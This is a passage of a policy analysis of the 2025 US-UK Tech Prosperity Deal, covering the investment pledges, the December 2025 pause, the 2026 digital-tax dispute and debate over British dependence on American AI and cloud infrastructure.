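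Not all of the £31 billion was American or new, either. AI Pathfinder is based in Britain, and without it the total falls to about £30.4 billion. Nscale had announced the Loughton site in January, so only Microsoft's involvement there was new. Microsoft's pledge includes the cost of continuing operations, and Google's includes spending on Google DeepMind, which was already in London. The two companies would presumably have spent some of that money anyway. Salesforce's pledge is more clearly additional, since it extends a $4 billion commitment from 2023. The government kept separate the renewed commitments from Oracle and Amazon and the £10 billion that Blackstone expected to invest in Northumberland.

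### What became of the pledges

Google's data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire is the clearest example of a completed project, but Google announced its opening alongside the deal, so construction must have started well before. Most of the other money was due over several years. Google's two-year pledge runs until the autumn of 2027, Microsoft's four-year pledge until about 2029 and Salesforce's until 2030, so it is too early to say whether these companies have kept their promises.

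OpenAI's part of the deal failed sooner. It had planned a data-centre project called Stargate UK with Nscale and Nvidia, and the government expected some of the first chips to go to Cobalt Park, in the new AI Growth Zone in the North East. Kirkwood writes that companies have since abandoned pledges linked to the deal, and cites a report in *The Guardian* on 9 April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out. The withdrawal removed the best-known AI developer from the package and left Nscale without the partner for which it had planned part of its capacity. The government never put a figure on OpenAI's contribution, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the withdrawal takes off the £31 billion.

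Kirkwood finds that public opinion is also largely against the data centre building programme on which the deal depends, and points to a local campaign in north Devon.

### The pause of December 2025

In mid-December *The New York Times* reported that Washington had suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal, and British officials confirmed it on 16 December. The Reuters headline, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (Smout, 2025), treated the memorandum and the company pledges, which were worth roughly $40 billion, as one deal. Washington paused its own cooperation under the memorandum, which gave it no power over Microsoft's or Google's spending. AISI and CAISI had been partners before the deal, and the memorandum left existing agreements between the two governments unchanged.

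The press gave different reasons for the pause, mostly from unnamed officials:

- *The New York Times*, as Smout reports, named Britain's online safety rules, the Digital Services Tax and restrictions on food.
- The *Financial Times* emphasised British rules on food and industrial goods, according to PYMNTS's *US Puts Tech Deal With UK on Hold*.
- ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* mentioned cars, pharmaceuticals and steel, and suggested that the pause might be a pressure tactic.

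Kratsios gave the only official American explanation, without naming a dispute. In a statement quoted by ITPro, he cited section III and said work could resume after Britain made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the May trade deal. This condition is narrower than the memorandum's, which refers to progress without singling out Britain.

It is also hard to reconcile with the state of the trade deal. The *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review*, from the business group BritishAmerican Business (BAB), records that by December Britain had carried out its promises on beef and ethanol. The United States had introduced the car quota and removed tariffs on civil aerospace, and the two sides had agreed in principle on pharmaceuticals. But the steel and aluminium quotas were not yet in place, and there had been little progress on non-tariff barriers such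 as product rules. BAB's December findings, published on the day British officials confirmed the pause, listed the Tech Prosperity Deal among the most positive developments (BAB, 2025).

Kratsios's complaint makes more sense if "commitments" includes Britain's promises to negotiate. Those promises cover food and industrial goods, so the *Financial Times* account fits section III best. The General Terms do not mention the Digital Services Tax or online safety, although Washington could have raised both in the talks on digital trade. The tax was a grievance, since American officials had complained about it in May and returned to it throughout 2026. Most likely, several disputes had built up and section III gave Washington a convenient way to press them together.

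The Online Safety Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been able to enforce those duties since March 2025, according to TechInformed. American politicians object to such laws partly because they see them as censorship, a complaint Vance had made in Paris.

Britain did not give way on any of these points in December. Ministers said the extra beef imports did not compromise food standards and that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax. By then Britain had conceded tariff-free beef and ethanol, along with whatever it had agreed on medicines. In return it had gained a 10% tariff on cars and a 25% rate on steel that no other country had, according to the ministerial statement *UK-US Trade* (UK Parliament, 2025).

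Kyle, by then trade secretary, had been in the United States the week before and agreed with American officials to continue negotiating in January. The government responded to the pause by seeking a quick return to talks, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

### The tax dispute in 2026

Talks on the Tech Prosperity Deal restarted in February 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Kirkwood, but the two sides made no progress on the digital services tax or online safety. On 23 April Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" unless it dropped the tax, saying, "They think they're going to make an easy buck" (Sutherland, 2026). The Treasury replied that the tax was "fair" (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In June Trump widened the threat to a 100% tariff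 on any country with such a tax (Ingham, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, 2026). British business groups warned that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions, according to Koopman (*UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*, 2026).

Burnham replaced Starmer in July. Before taking office, he had suggested he would regulate technology companies more firmly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism", Kirkwood writes. British diplomats were meanwhile telling Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

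In August Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the tariff threat was "not a bluff" and accused Britain of treating American companies as "piggy banks". The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) argued that Britain would probably have to yield, because the tax raised £944 million in the last financial year while British exports to the United States were worth £200 billion. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since tariffs apply to goods and most of those exports are services, but a 100% tariff would still put far more than £944 million of trade at risk.

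The day after that article appeared, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported a concession, though it may be smaller than it sounds. According to a Politico report cited by Kirkwood, ministers were willing to discuss the tax but intended to replace it only once "a global solution" was in place. Britain had described the tax in much the same way when it introduced it. But Burnham's government was now prepared to discuss it with Washington under threat of tariffs, whereas Starmer's ministers had said in December that they would not negotiate it away.

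Campaign groups, by contrast, urged Burnham on 21 September to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). He met Trump in New York the next day. By then Greer had also complained that Britain's alignment with the European Union was making it harder to expand the trade deal, as reported in Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026).

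At the end of October, Kirkwood described the Tech Prosperity Deal as only partly revived, with the disputes over tax and online safety unresolved. The two governments had not announced a settlement by early December 2026, a year after the pause.

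## The argument over British dependence on American AI

In September 2025 Nick Clegg told a television industry conference in Cambridge that Britain was "a kind of vassal state technologically". Clegg had been deputy prime minister and later a senior executive at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. BusinessCloud reported that he dismissed the Tech Prosperity Deal as "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley". He thought American companies already had most of the investments under way and had only sped them up for Trump's visit.

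Other critics agreed that the deal would deepen British dependence on American AI, meaning reliance on suppliers that Britain could not replace quickly if they withdrew or changed their terms. The critics argued that American companies own and run the infrastructure, that promising British companies sell up or move abroad because they lack growth capital, that investment buys influence over British tax and regulation, and that Washington could cut off Britain's access.

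### Who owns and runs the infrastructure

Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning, writing for RUSI, asked how sovereign Britain's new AI infrastructure could be if American companies fund, design, build and operate it. The best figures on this come from the cloud market, in which customers rent computing power instead of buying their own machines. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, investigated that market and found it highly concentrated. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) gives these shares of supply for 2024:

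| Supplier | Rented processing, storage and networking | Services for building and running applications |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Microsoft and AWS together hold between 60% and 80% of the market for basic cloud computing. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) presents these figures as shares of British spending, but the CMA defined the markets to include the European Economic Area as well as Britain. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and the CMA thought Microsoft and AWS were also the largest suppliers to the public sector.

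Large market shares matter more because customers cannot easily leave. Fewer than 1% change provider in a year, partly because providers charge fees for moving data out and providers' systems work differently from one another. That comes close to the definition of dependence, although the figures cover cloud computing in general. The CMA found that AI had not yet changed cloud competition much, and that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented the specialised chips.

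The government has also brought American AI models into public services. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on the day Kyle renamed AISI, records the two sides' "shared intention" to work together on the opportunities of advanced AI. Anthropic said the work would focus on using its model Claude to improve how people find government information and services online. The government later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, initially for people looking for work. Kyle signed a similar memorandum with Sam Altman of OpenAI on 21 July 2025, which OpenAI (2025) said would speed up AI adoption and support the Action Plan.

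So an agreement to explore possibilities with Anthropic led to the company becoming a supplier. In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, an article for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Turobov (2025) argues that such contracts are dangerous when the government cannot inspect the system, control the data or change supplier, which leaves it with only "rented access". By this standard, an American supplier is acceptable if the contract gives Britain enough control, and even a British one could be unacceptable without it. This test is more useful than nationality because ministers can apply it to each contract.

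According to Katja Bego of Chatham House, in *Starmer’s tech deal is a national security gamble*, ministers replied that advanced American infrastructure in Britain would help the country develop more sovereign capabilities of its own. Data centres do bring skills, and British researchers and companies may get computing power sooner, but a private data centre in Britain is still not sovereign compute in Clifford's sense.

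The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported the deal. Its head of UK and EU digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said in ITIF's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal Demonstrates Digital Solidarity, Says Center for Data Innovation* (2025) that leadership among allies "is not a zero-sum contest". Britain would get investment and better public services, while the United States would get closer ties with a strong research partner. Bhatti is probably right that both countries gain, but this doesn't answer the critics, because Britain can benefit from buying American computing power and still find it very hard to stop.

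### Start-ups and growth capital

Clegg also said that British technology companies have to go to California as soon as they show any scale or ambition, because Britain lacks growth capital, the money companies need to expand once they have a working business. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning made the same argument, citing DeepMind, which Google bought for £400 million in 2014, and Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company that its American competitor IonQ bought in the summer of 2025. They welcomed Nvidia's plan to invest another $2 billion in British AI start-ups, but thought many of those companies might then move to the United States to raise more money.

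Two sales eleven years apart are too few to show how often such sales happen, and a sale isn't always a loss to the country. DeepMind still does much of its research in London. But Britain lost the power to decide what happens to DeepMind, which is why Turobov describes the result as influence without sovereign control.

The government's figures are more encouraging about start-ups than about what happens to them later. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a UK government press release of June 2026, reports 297 specialist semiconductor firms in 2024/25, up from 210 two years earlier. It adds that Fractile and Olix, two British chip start-ups, have raised more than £320 million between them. Clegg had complained that companies outgrow British investors, and ministers effectively agreed with him. They backed a new fund for British AI hardware companies with up to £150 million from the British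 Business Bank, the bank's largest ever fund investment. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will lead the fund.

Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great* (2025) that American companies would crowd out British ones even without acquisitions, by taking the most lucrative parts of the industry and leaving British firms "to fight over the leftovers". The article gives no example of a British firm losing business this way. Nscale, a British firm, instead expanded its plans because of its work with Microsoft and Nvidia. But growing with American partners is also risky, as OpenAI's withdrawal from Stargate UK showed.

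### Influence over tax and regulation

Davies wrote that the companies pledging £31 billion "are not charities" and would want something in return, though it was unclear what. Bego mentioned talk that Britain would have to relax some of its rules. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning pointed out that the companies investing in British AI had lobbied against the Online Safety Act.

Tax provides little support for this claim, because the Digital Services Tax survived both the deal and the tariff threats of 2026. Competition policy supports it better. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Microsoft and AWS had "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose rules of conduct on each company. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations for the time being. It relied instead on voluntary steps by the two companies,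 such as cutting data transfer fees and making their systems work together better, and said it would review progress in six months.

In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), the London law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and noted that no statutory framework exists for enforcing the companies' promises. Smaller cloud providers had complained that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

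This is suggestive, but no evidence ties the decision to the investments. Macfarlanes offers two other possible reasons: the CMA's digital markets unit had about 60 staff instead of the planned 200, and ministers wanted lighter regulation to promote growth. The CMA also announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software when it shelved the cloud investigations, which makes it less likely that Microsoft's £22 billion pledge had protected the company.

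Clegg's view of the deal also weakens the claim about influence. If the companies were going to build most of these data centres anyway, Britain had little reason to make concessions to get them. Investment looks like a weaker source of leverage than tariffs or access to the best models, which was Reynolds's main concern in rejecting an AI law.

### The access cut of June 2026

In October 2025 Turobov warned that American export controls, sanctions and cloud contracts gave Washington a "kill switch" over foreign users. Bego had already cited a precedent from March 2025, when the Trump administration used Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, as leverage. Both were writing about what Washington might do to an ally. In June 2026 it cut off foreign access to leading AI models, though not to put pressure on Britain.

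According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21pm Eastern time (10:21pm in London) on 12 June. The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers because, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

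British and American users therefore lost access to the two models, while Anthropic's other models kept working. The two were still unavailable on 22 June, so the suspension lasted at least ten days. It was temporary, as Stan (2026) writes in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that Washington blocked foreign access "for a time".

In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, and called the order a misunderstanding. AISI and the US government had both helped to test the safeguards before the launch, but the order still applied to Britain.

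The episode confirms that Washington can do what Turobov described, at a few hours' notice or less and without consulting allies. It is weaker evidence on whether Washington would single out Britain, since the order treated all foreigners alike. The immediate damage was limited because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's. By the definition of dependence, Britain could replace these two models quickly, but the obvious replacements were also American, and the US government could have issued the same order to their makers.

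It also exposed a gap in the ministers' argument about British soil, because the directive applied according to people's nationality, not the location of the machines. A British user of Fable 5 would have lost access even if the model had run in Essex. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, a critical article from September 2025, had conceded that the Tech Prosperity Deal might help British sovereignty by securing lasting access to the leading American laboratories. The deal did not protect that access in June.

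In July, MPs on the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. They called on the government to set out a strategy for sovereign AI.

### The government's hedges

Ministers had started to hedge before the June order. In an April 2026 speech, Kendall said that AI sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies" and was "not about isolationism". She said Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, as reported in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Narayan argued similarly in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* that Britain needed enough leverage to make its own choices, but did not need to own every layer of the technology.

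On 8 June, four days before Anthropic's models became unavailable, Kendall launched the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which SC Media UK calls an "AI sovereignty plan". The largest part is £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. Of that, £400 million will buy new kinds of chips. The government has promised £150 million of the £400 million in advance for chips that run trained AI models, hoping that British start-ups will win the orders. Another £120 million will help companies design and test chips, and £45 million will go on skills.

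The advance commitment gives young companies a customer as well as a grant. Ministers noted that 5% of the world market for AI chips could bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, but they did not estimate how likely that was. The supercomputer will count as sovereign compute, but it will still rely on American suppliers if it resembles the latest public machine, Zenith at Cambridge, which the American companies Dell and AMD built.

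The government's commitments are small compared with private ones. The supercomputer's budget is about a thirtieth of Microsoft's £22 billion pledge. In October the government promised another £60 million for its £500 million Sovereign AI fund. Technology executives had asked for £20 billion in an open letter in September (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Companies like theirs would benefit from the money, so the figure is more a funding request than an estimate of need.

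Critics also thought the spending lacked a plan. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a brief published by the Bennett School of Public Policy and two other Cambridge groups, had warned that a fragmented approach was itself creating dependencies, and that research, industrial policy and public purchasing needed to work together. UKAI, the trade body that had welcomed the Paris refusal, was asking for a dedicated sovereign AI plan by October 2026, according to Woollacott's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (2026).

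The Council for Science and Technology, the government's top scientific advisory body, gave the most practical version of this advice. Its July 2026 letter to Narayan became public on 19 October. According to *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026), the council wanted ministers to decide "where national capability matters" and "where dependence is acceptable". It recommended mapping Britain's AI infrastructure, putting one official in charge of coordinating investment, and strengthening skills, research and access to data. It also wanted trials of British models in health care and national security, using public supercomputers.

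EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) adds that the council wanted Britain to keep trusted access to the leading models while developing selected capabilities at home. This is more realistic than trying to replace American AI altogether, but it leaves ministers with the hard task of choosing which services must keep running if access stops.

Stan reports that George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, wanted Britain to have some AI that it could use without anyone's permission, especially with AI now built into defence, health care and critical infrastructure. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big laboratories and proposed smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The council had suggested considering an open-source British model that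 the institute had proposed. Such a model could keep a basic service going during a cut-off, but it would not replace a frontier model in work that needs one.

Clegg doubts that this effort can achieve much. According to City AM's *Sir Nick Clegg* page, he called the debate over AI sovereignty "slightly dishonest" because Britain is of "marginal relevance" as a technology power. This fits with his "vassal state" remark, since he thinks Britain is dependent and too small to change that. His objection is strong against any promise to rival American frontier laboratories, but weaker against the council's advice to seek only abilities that Britain could afford.

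### Europe, other allies and China

Britain could also share the cost with other countries. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends "sovereignty by coalition" over "hopeless attempts at autarky", because dozens of countries need similar technology for public services and have the same worries about their suppliers. Its model is GOV.UK, because friendly governments have copied and adapted the site's code.

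Bego wanted Britain to work with Europe in particular. Germany and France were backing efforts to build a European "stack" of technology, and the Dutch company ASML had announced a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral, a French AI developer. In Bego's view, Britain had been "conspicuously absent" from these efforts, although its research and capital markets could have given it a leading role. Turobov favoured a wider group, including Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, that would agree common standards and bargain jointly with the large companies.

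Turobov also proposed reserving a growing share of public AI contracts outside defence for British-owned companies based in Britain. That would give them steady customers, but public services might have to accept weaker products in the meantime. Burnham has moved a little in this direction. On taking office he promised to use public procurement to back British industry, and he gave Narayan a place at cabinet meetings, as Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports.

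The critics do not propose replacing the United States with China. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning say outright that Chinese investment in AI infrastructure is not the alternative, and Turobov's coalition is meant to reduce reliance on both countries. Davies mentions the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but as an example to imitate, and suggests Britain could be a "fast follower" that waits to see which advances prove useful and then produces cheaper versions itself.

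Chinese models raise different problems from Chinese investment. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy already running on a British computer, so such a model would protect a user against the kind of order Anthropic received in June. The user would still depend on the Chinese developer for new versions and would have to check the model for security flaws. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted by SC Media UK, similarly said that open-weight models from any country can give a business control over its daily operations, but that a strategic dependency remains if the most capable models belong to companies abroad.
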